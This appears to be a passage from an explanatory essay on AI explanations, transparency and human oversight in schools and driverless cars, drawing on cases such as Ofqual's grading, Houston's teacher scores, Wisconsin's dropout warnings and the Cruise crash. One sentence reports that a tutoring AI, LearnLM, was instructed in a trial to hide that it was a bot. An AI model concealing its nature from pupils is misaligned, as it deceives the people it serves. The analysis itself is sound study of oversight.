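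On 13 August pupils received their A-level results. About 39% of the grades were lower than those their schools had submitted. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages the same day, so a determined reader could find out how the model worked. Most people can't learn that much about a commercial risk predictor.

Pupils could do much less with that information than they might have expected. Only a school could appeal, and only on limited grounds. It could argue, for example, that someone had used the wrong data, or that its past results were a poor guide because it had recently started admitting girls. No one could appeal on the ground that a pupil was better than her rank or that her work deserved a higher grade. She could sit an exam in the autumn, but by then she might have lost her university place. Ministers promised at the last moment that schools could appeal using mock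 exam results. Ofqual published the rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

Pupils protested, newspapers ran stories about high achievers at struggling schools, and members of Parliament heard from angry families. Scotland had already abandoned its own adjusted grades. On 17 August Ofqual and the government reversed course and let each pupil keep the higher of the school's grade and the model's.

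Publishing the method helped critics explain why the results were unfair, although families could see many of the downgrades without it. Political pressure changed the grades, and it worked because hundreds of thousands of pupils received their results on the same morning. When a tutoring program misjudges one pupil, she has no such group to protest with her. The reversal probably also gave many pupils higher grades than they would have achieved in an exam, since the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

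### Houston's teacher scores

The school district in Houston, Texas, used software called EVAAS, from the company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores compared with the software's predictions. The district used these estimates in deciding whose contracts to end. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate the estimates, and the district did not check them either.

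The teachers' union sued. Under the US Constitution, a public employer can't dismiss an employee who has a protected interest in the job without due process, which includes a fair chance to challenge the reasons. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the union's due process claim go to trial. He reasoned that a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that a teacher who couldn't check the calculation had no meaningful way to show the error. He rejected the union's argument that the scores were too irrational to use.

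Known mistakes were also hard to correct. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and could change everyone else's scores. A teacher might therefore have had a correct explanation of her score and good evidence that it was wrong, but still been unable to get it changed.

The judge decided only that the claim deserved a trial, though people sometimes describe his ruling as a finding that the scores were unconstitutional. The parties settled later that year, before any trial. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The judge had suggested this kind of remedy, because a public body can stop basing dismissals on a secret method without forcing the company to reveal it.

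Vredenburgh's proposal would give people the main rules and an expert to help them. With that help, a teacher assessed by EVAAS might have learned that pupils' progress counted, but she would not have learned that someone had linked her to the wrong class. To find an error like that, she would have needed the data and a way to repeat the calculation.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Early-warning systems are supposed to let schools act before a student fails, but even an accurate system can produce many false alarms. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) gives an invented example of a system that predicts whether 1,000 students will pass a physics exam and is correct for 93% of them. It flags 80 students as likely to fail, but 50 of them pass, and it misses 20 of the 50 who fail. A teacher who gets a warning about one student needs to know how uncertain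 that prediction is, and she can't work that out from the overall accuracy.

From 2012, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). It used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school, such as test scores, absences, family income and race, to estimate the probability that the pupil would finish high school on time. School staff could log in and see a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

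*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. The scores ranked pupils sensibly by risk but consistently underestimated their chance of graduating. Reading the high-risk label as a forecast of dropping out would have been wrong for more than two-thirds of the pupils who received it.

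To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used regression discontinuity. The system labelled pupils high risk if their estimated probability of graduating was below about 0.755 (a threshold of 0.785 minus a margin of about 0.03). Pupils with estimated probabilities of 0.754 and 0.756 are almost identical on average, but the first would be labelled high risk and the second moderate. If schools gave more help to high-risk pupils and the help worked, graduation rates should be higher just on the high-risk side of the line.

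Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff for the high-risk label, from districts that had used the system. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.0 to 11.6 points. At the cutoff between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, and the interval again included zero.

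The study does not rule out an effect of 5 points, which would be valuable, or no effect at all. The method measures only the effect of the label on pupils near the line, so it would miss a benefit if schools gave the same useful help to pupils on both sides of it. But other evidence suggests that warnings achieve little on their own. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which an early-warning system slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no detectable effect on the other outcomes measured, such as low grades and suspensions.

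One likely reason is that schools can't work out what to do from a label alone. The department advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first and offered training. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody collected systematic data on what they did. A counsellor who agreed with a warning might also have no tutor or social worker to send.

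Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores at all. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils it ranked as most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about individual pupils. They argue that the two groups would benefit about equally from extra help, so the state could direct resources to struggling schools. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. But this approach would overlook struggling pupils at successful schools, who may be the pupils individual warnings are meant for.

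The scores also differed by race among pupils who were equally likely to graduate. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils scored around 0.35 and other pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore help white pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races. Pupils who spoke to reporters had a different objection, that the system labelled Black and Hispanic pupils as high risk too often. Both problems can exist together, because the pupils were comparing whole groups and the researchers were comparing pupils with equal chances of graduating. A teacher looking at one pupil's score could not have seen either problem, however well the system explained that score.

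In The Markup's *We're Not Living a “Predicted” Life* (2023), two Black students recall that many other students were surprised to learn of the system when the two shared a news story about it. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, says in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that people who gave her a second chance had helped her. She objected that the system was "already labeling" pupils. The department withdrew the scores in October 2023, and its letter to districts (Wisconsin DPI, 2023) described this as a pause while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and students.

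### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems that schools, colleges or others use to:

- decide who gets a place at an institution
- evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the result steers their later learning
- assess what level of education someone should receive
- watch for cheating during tests

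An automated essay grader is clearly on the list. An adaptive tutor that estimates a pupil's skill and picks her next exercises probably is too, but a chatbot that only answers questions about fractions may not be. A company can argue that its product isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the product profiles people, as many learner models and dropout predictors do. The Act already bans systems that infer pupils' emotions from biometric data such as their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

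Three articles matter most for explanation and intervention. Article 13 requires the company that makes a high-risk system to design it so that the school can interpret its output, and to supply instructions covering its accuracy, limits and known risks. This information goes to the school, so parents don't automatically see it.

Article 14 requires the company to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the temptation to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements overlap with two of the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues, causal power and epistemic access. The Act also requires the school to assign oversight to people with suitable training, authority and support. Even with these powers, overseers might just approve what the system produces.

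Under Article 86, a pupil can ask her school to explain a decision that it relied on a high-risk system to make. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must then describe clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision. A pupil rejected by a college could learn that a low predicted score had counted against her, but she would have to use the college's appeals process or another law to challenge the rejection.

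Most of these duties do not yet apply to schools and companies. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It is less clear when Article 86 will have practical force, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but applies only to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk.

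Kieser and colleagues worry that the Act treats too much educational software as high-risk. They think the paperwork could discourage useful low-stakes tools, such as programs that give feedback on practice questions, and they ask for finer categories. Their concern is reasonable for a program that a pupil can ignore, but less persuasive for one that chooses her work every day, because a long series of small decisions can hold a pupil back as much as one bad grade.

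Separate vehicle legislation mostly governs cars, so Articles 13 and 14 of the Act do not apply directly to driving software. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only certain listed uses, which do not include driving a car. When the duties take effect, a pupil in France will therefore have a clearer right to an explanation of her grade than a cyclist hit by a driverless car will have to an explanation of why it hit her.

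### The EU court's ruling on explanations

Europe's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people some rights over automated decisions. If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and no human is meaningfully involved, they can usually ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

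In case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice explained in February 2025 what that phrase requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her credit too weak. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, would not tell her enough to understand the result.

The court held that she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result from her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

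The court's suggestion about different data is practical for schools. A school could tell a family what their daughter's predicted dropout risk would have been without her postcode, which is easier to understand than a Shapley value. The trade-secret procedure would have helped the Houston teachers, because a judge could have examined the code without SAS publishing it.

The ruling concerned credit, and it applies in full only to decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. A school could argue that its teachers make the decisions and the software only advises them. But in an earlier case, also about credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. A school that moves every pupil with a low score to an easier class, with a teacher signing off only as a formality, might therefore owe an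 explanation.

### England's standards for AI in schools

England is outside the EU, so neither the AI Act nor the 2025 ruling binds its schools. The UK kept a version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more decisions by software alone, but for significant ones they must still tell people about the decision, let them respond, and provide human review on request.

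The Department for Education also publishes product safety standards for generative AI in schools, updated in January 2026. Under these standards, suppliers should filter harmful content, record and report misuse, protect pupils' data, test products before release and provide a way to complain. The 2026 version added protections for pupils' thinking and wellbeing. For example, a tutoring product should lead pupils towards an answer in steps instead of giving it to them, which fits the results of the Turkish experiment with ChatGPT. It should also avoid presenting itself as a person. LearnLM was instructed in its trial to hide that it was a bot, which would be hard to defend under the current standards.

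These standards are guidance, and a parent can't sue a supplier for falling short of them. They cover only generative AI, so they don't apply to an older dropout predictor that just produces a score. They are most useful when schools are choosing what to buy. A school that refuses products without a usable record of their conversations with pupils can protect all its pupils before any of them has to complain.

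### What can a parent get in practice?

Suppose a school has moved a twelve-year-old to a lower maths group because a program rated her weak at fractions. Her parents might want to know that a program was involved, learn why it gave that rating, have a teacher check the rating, or take her out of the program.

| What the parents want | What the law in the EU or England may give them | Likely difficulty |
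|---|---|---|
| Notice | Information about how the school uses her data; in the EU, direct notice of high-risk AI once those duties apply | The school may mention the program only in a long privacy policy |
| Reasons | A copy of her data; for significant automated decisions, an explanation of the logic | A choice of exercises probably isn't significant enough |
| Human review | Review of significant decisions that software made alone | The school may reply that a teacher made the decision |
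| Refusal | A right to object to some uses of her data | The school can continue if it has strong enough reasons |

The right to refuse educational AI is the hardest form of control for parents to get. A state school usually processes pupils' data because it needs to for teaching. It doesn't rely on parents' consent, so parents can't stop the processing simply by withdrawing consent. England has a stronger rule for systems that recognise pupils by their fingerprints or faces, for example to pay for lunch. The school needs a parent's written consent, must stop if the child objects, and must offer an alternative. Parliament could extend this rule to AI tutors, but schools may need another teacher to offer an alternative to a maths program, whereas a swipe card can replace a fingerprint scan.

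Parents in the United States have no general federal right to an explanation. They can inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones, but they can't use this process to dispute a teacher's judgement about a grade.

The right to see and correct data exists in all three places, and it may be the most useful one here. If the parents find that the program recorded three answers on a day when their daughter was ill and her brother was using the tablet, they can show that the rating is unreliable without understanding the model. They can then ask the school to delete those answers and have a teacher test her on paper. Most parents will have more success asking the maths teacher than citing the GDPR, and the school can do this voluntarily in an afternoon.

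## Does transparency earn public trust, and is that trust well placed?

Most parents will never ask a school how its software rates their child, and most robotaxi passengers will never read a safety report, so they decide whether to trust these systems with much less information. Companies and governments often hope that transparency will earn the public's trust, but a company can gain trust without deserving it.

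"Trust" can refer to a feeling, which researchers measure with questionnaires, or to behaviour, such as accepting a system's advice or letting a car steer. The behaviour is called reliance. A pupil whose school requires a tutoring program relies on it whether or not she trusts it, and a driver who says she distrusts her car may still look at her phone while it steers. Calibrated trust means relying heavily on a system where it is reliable and little where it is not, so researchers can measure it only if they know when the system was wrong.

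In an invented example, a teacher gets a pass-or-fail prediction for each of 100 pupils from a risk predictor that is correct for 80 of them. She can accept each prediction or choose the opposite.

| Teacher's decision (invented numbers) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 60 | 66 |
| Rejects correct advice (under-reliance) | 20 | 14 |
| Accepts wrong advice (over-reliance) | 8 | 14 |
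| Rejects wrong advice | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final decisions | 72 | 72 |

With explanations, the teacher accepts 80 predictions instead of 68, so a company could report that explanations increased trust. But she makes no more correct decisions than before, because only six of the 12 extra predictions she accepts are correct. She would have done better by accepting every prediction, which would have given her 80 correct decisions.

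### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions, close to what people managed alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review or gave a short argument for an answer to the test question.

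The AI's advice made people more accurate. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

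The book reviews were an exception, where explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes there were obvious.

They chose an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Earlier researchers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but usually with an AI that was much better at the task than the people were. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, for example, people with AI help correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive 75% of the time, compared with 51% for people alone and 87% for the AI alone. When the AI is that much better, anything that persuades people to agree with it will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

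Bansal and colleagues also tried giving an argument for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but when they doubted its answer they still had to find the right one, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can make people feel more trust even if it contains no information. In one experiment, Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was just "because I have to make copies".

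Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, repeated the idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although she disliked salad. Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

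| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In one study, more people felt that they understood the algorithm after reading empty explanations than after reading real ones. Real explanations did produce stronger agreement about trust, with six people strongly agreeing compared with three in the empty group. The groups were tiny and everyone had a background in IT, so the exact numbers mean little. But the study shows why comparing explanations with no explanation is not enough. If trust rises, the cause may be the content or just the presence of a reason.

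Explanations can mislead specialists too. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes an experiment in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used popular tools for explaining models. They often misread the tools' charts and became too confident in the models, even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense.

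However, bad explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. Many people have opinions about pop songs, so they may notice a bad reason more easily than they would in an unfamiliar subject.

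A recent experiment suggests that fluent writing can increase the feeling of trust. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people technical charts that explained models' predictions, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers did not test whether people could tell good predictions from bad ones. They told the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy, and one description mentioned that heat maps had helped factory inspectors find more defects. Some of the extra trust may have come from reading about these favourable results rather than from understanding the chart better.

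### Do people and AI make better decisions together?

Individual experiments on this question disagree. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% CI: 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people who are good at a task can also tell which advice to reject.

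Neither giving explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results, according to the study quoted in Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a much larger analysis, this time of experiments with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the papers, extract the numbers and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

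Unlike the 2024 analysis, the new one found that explanations were linked to larger gains over people working alone. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people's trust is calibrated, because an explanation that simply makes people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are will produce the same gain. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without them in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. They checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the data may also contain errors.

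### When checking is cheaper than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that these results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If understanding the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip the explanation and accept the answer. They give Bansal's reasoning questions as an example, since reading the AI's argument takes about as long as thinking through the question.

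They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a route through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, which were tiring to solve, it led people to accept fewer of them. But when the same route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which took much more work to use, people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did without any explanation.

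In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the participants accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result is not surprising because the colour made the error easy to see. In a separate study, Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the payment for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, and over-reliance fell. People check more when checking is easy or correct answers pay more, so careless acceptance is not just a fixed human weakness.

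This account reconciles most of the experiments. An explanation can improve decisions if it lets a person check the answer with less effort than solving the task alone would take. The highlighted route in a large maze does this. An empty explanation doesn't, because it contains nothing to check. Neither do a few highlighted words in a beer review, because the reader still has to read the rest to know whether the drinker liked the beer.

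The explanation doesn't have to be faithful for this purpose. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves the exit is right, even if the AI found the exit some other way. Faithfulness still matters for other purposes, such as repairing the AI.

The mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error. A real system can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Anyone can also prove the answer to a maze by tracing the path, but few questions about pupils or traffic have answers that are so easy to prove.

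### How closely do people read explanations?

In a later experiment, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out, a task that schools face. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling people to choose the wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation that came with it.

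This is less damning than it sounds, because the hidden instruction was in the easiest case. The AI agreed there with what every participant had already chosen, so they had little reason to read further. People also took longer when the AI disagreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions. But the AI alone was right about 73% of the time, so they could have done as well by accepting every suggestion without reading anything.

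If people read so little, a single number might be more useful than a list of reasons. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. People without AI help were right 78.0% of the time, and those who saw only the AI's answer were right 79.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.5% when people also saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and to 81.5% when they saw how accurate the AI was for similar people. Telling people only that the AI was 80% accurate overall made little difference.

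People who saw the AI's confidence scores rejected more of its wrong answers when the scores were low. But the researchers had also included wrong answers with high scores, and people accepted those more often than participants who saw no scores. Confidence scores can help people judge how much to trust an AI only if the scores accurately reflect how likely it is to be right. Silent failures in cars are a hard case because the software may be most confident when it has missed something entirely.

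Explanations can also make people reject advice for no good reason. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant information. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

### A teacher and a driver

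Suppose a teacher can accept an AI's mark for an essay, use its explanation to check the mark, or mark the essay herself. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's mark is wrong. Using invented numbers, suppose checking takes *c* = 3 minutes, marking from scratch takes *s* = 10 minutes, and the harm done by a wrong mark is equivalent to *L* = 60 minutes. If checking always reveals an error, and she then marks the essay herself, the average total of time and harm for each option is as follows:

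| Teacher's choice | Average cost | AI wrong 1 time in 5 | AI wrong 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the mark | *pL* | 12 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Check it | *c* + *ps* | 5 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Mark the essay herself | *s* | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Checking the AI's marks is the best choice when it is often wrong. When it is rarely wrong, accepting every mark is better on average, so the occasional wrong mark will probably go unnoticed. Most of the harm from a wrong mark falls on the pupil. A teacher who considers only the five minutes she might spend dealing with a complaint would expect to lose one minute on average by accepting a mark, even when the AI is wrong one time in five. A school could give teachers more reason to check by re-marking a random sample of essays and asking them about the errors they missed.

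She also probably couldn't check an essay mark in three minutes. If the AI flags a sign error in line four of a pupil's algebra problem, she can look at line four. If it flags a lack of evidence in an essay and quotes two weak paragraphs, she can confirm that they are weak, but the evidence might be in a paragraph that it didn't quote. To rule that out, she has to read the whole essay, which is most of the work of marking it. The explanation can therefore help her check a particular criticism much more than it can help her check the mark.

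For a driver in an emergency, the quickest check is usually to look at the road. This fits the takeover experiments, where the most useful information directed drivers' attention outside the car, and some displays raised trust without a matching improvement in awareness. The teacher's arithmetic also applies to supervising a car. A driver whose car makes a serious mistake once in several thousand miles will almost never see one on any particular glance, so she may stop checking even though one mistake could kill her.

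### What the public thinks

Much of the public has never used a driverless car or an AI tutor, and surveys mostly record feelings about them. In early 2025, the motoring organisation AAA asked US drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, would be afraid to, or were unsure. Sixty-one percent were afraid and 13% would trust the vehicle, compared with 66% and 9% a year earlier. The question covers self-driving vehicles in general, so someone who would happily ride in a Waymo but not in an unfamiliar company's car has no good way to answer it.

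Public opinion about AI in schools depends heavily on what the AI would do. In the 2025 poll by PDK, a US association of educators, 49% supported teachers using AI to prepare lessons, down from 62% the year before, and nearly seven in ten opposed giving AI software access to pupils' grades and other personal information. RAND, a research organisation, found in 2025 that 61% of parents thought greater use of AI would harm pupils' critical thinking, compared with 22% of school district leaders.

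These surveys don't show whether explanations would change anyone's mind. In a 2024 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 57% of US adults did say businesses could reduce their concerns by being transparent about how they use AI. But that question was about disclosing the use of AI, not explaining its decisions, and people can be wrong about what would reassure them.

Experience seems to matter more. The market research company J.D. Power has found that people who have ridden in a robotaxi are much more confident in driverless cars than people who haven't. A good ride may have reassured them, but people who were already confident were also more likely to take one.

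An experiment can separate these influences by randomly assigning what people see. Behzad and colleagues cite one by Ahn and colleagues (2024), which compared how trust was affected by making a model interpretable and by showing people how well its predictions turned out. Showing people the outcomes significantly increased trust, while interpretability had no consistent effect. The experiment did not involve cars or schools, but it suggests that Waymo's crash figures may increase public trust more than a screen showing what the car has detected.

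Such screens can still calm people. MIT Technology Review describes a test ride in an Uber self-driving car, where passengers were encouraged to watch a "pacifier" screen that coloured hazards orange and red and safe areas blue. A passenger who felt calmer had no better evidence that the car would avoid the hazards. But the strange image made Upol Ehsan, a researcher who took the ride, more aware of how odd the experience was.

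### How Cruise lost its regulators' trust

Companies can also lose trust through their own conduct. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

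By the next morning, Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise told journalists about the human driver and its own car's braking but left out the dragging. In meetings with regulators, its staff played or tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later.

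A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no evidence of a plan to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the next month, citing the cost and growing competition.

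An explanation on the car's dashboard could not have repaired this loss of trust. A message such as "pulling over after a side impact" would have been faithful, because it named what caused the car to move, but it would have misdescribed the crash and left out that a woman was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct their software. But the regulators also needed to know that Cruise would report the next serious failure without being asked, and only its conduct over time could have shown them that.

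An effect on national opinion is harder to find. In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers afraid of self-driving vehicles rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, before the crash, and was 66% in early 2024. People in San Francisco may have reacted differently, but Cruise's cars came off the road because regulators lost trust in the company, and they could legally demand the full video and suspend its permits. A passenger can do neither, so when she gets into a driverless car she is also trusting a regulator to find out what the company has left out.

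## Why does understanding a system fall short of controlling it?

A passenger who knows what is wrong with a car still can't change it, which is partly why she depends on a regulator. A supervising driver or a teacher can intervene, but to correct an error they must notice that something may be wrong, judge correctly what the problem is and what to do about it, and act before the harm occurs. The action must also take effect. An explanation helps mostly with judging the problem and choosing a response.

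Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, divides a driver's readiness in a similar way. A driver may look at the road without understanding what is happening there, and she may want to step in before she can drive safely. Feng notes that these parts of readiness do not all develop at the same speed. In one example, a car nearing roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." She may have understood the situation or merely complied with the request, and the exchange has used up some of the time she had to take over.

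### The arithmetic of an intervention

Suppose a car makes an error it does not detect, and a supervising driver has a few seconds to correct it.

| Situation | Notices | Judges correctly | Acts in time | Act takes effect | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 15% |
| Better explanation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 23% |
| Double the chance of acting in time | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 31% |
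| Better explanation that takes time to read | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 15% |

Each figure is conditional on success at the earlier steps. The 0.3, for example, is the chance of acting in time among drivers who have noticed the problem and judged it correctly. A researcher who measured the four steps in separate experiments could not simply multiply the results, because drivers who notice a hazard early probably also judge it better and have more time to act.

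Even if an explanation made every driver's judgement correct, the total would rise only to 26%, because most drivers would still act too late. In the last row, the explanation improves judgement by half but takes so long that the delay cancels the benefit.

A teacher usually has days rather than seconds to respond, so her weak point is different. Suppose a tutoring program underestimates a pupil, and the teacher's four chances are 0.2, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9. She then corrects the error about 10% of the time. If a better explanation of the estimate raises the second figure to 0.9, she corrects it about 15% of the time. If instead a weekly list of pupils whose estimates have suddenly dropped raises the first figure to 0.6, she corrects it about 31% of the time.

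The last step can fail too. Wisconsin's schools received dropout warnings, for instance, but had no guidelines on how to act on them.

### Meaningful human control

These calculations count successful corrections, but they don't show whether the right people are in control or who should answer for a failure. Philosophers discuss those questions as problems of meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many people doubted that having a human somewhere in the process was enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned it into a philosophical theory in 2018, and *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applied the theory to cars that drive themselves under a driver's supervision.

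The theory has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A child in the road is a reason to stop, for example, so a car should stop when a child is there and carry on when the road is clear. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must both understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does.

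Engineers often use a weaker idea of control. Michon's 1985 model of driving has three levels: planning a route, choosing manoeuvres, and operating the steering and pedals. A robotaxi passenger who picks the destination could count as in control at the first level. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too low, because someone can set a general plan without understanding or influencing how the car carries it out.

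In one respect, though, their own theory is more permissive, because the people whose reasons matter need not be in the car or acting at the time. A car that reliably obeys traffic law responds to the lawmakers' reasons. A car could therefore do more of the driving and also be under more human control, if its designers had made it respond well to the right reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale from proximal ones, which are close to the action (such as wanting to steer right now), to distal ones, which are further from it and more general (such as wanting to get home safely). They use the scale to examine a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path and the driver did not brake.

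The car responded to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But he also wanted to reach his destination alive, and the car failed to respond to that reason when it did not detect the lorry or recognise that he was in no position to step in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car whose driver ignores repeated warnings could gradually slow down and stop in the emergency lane.

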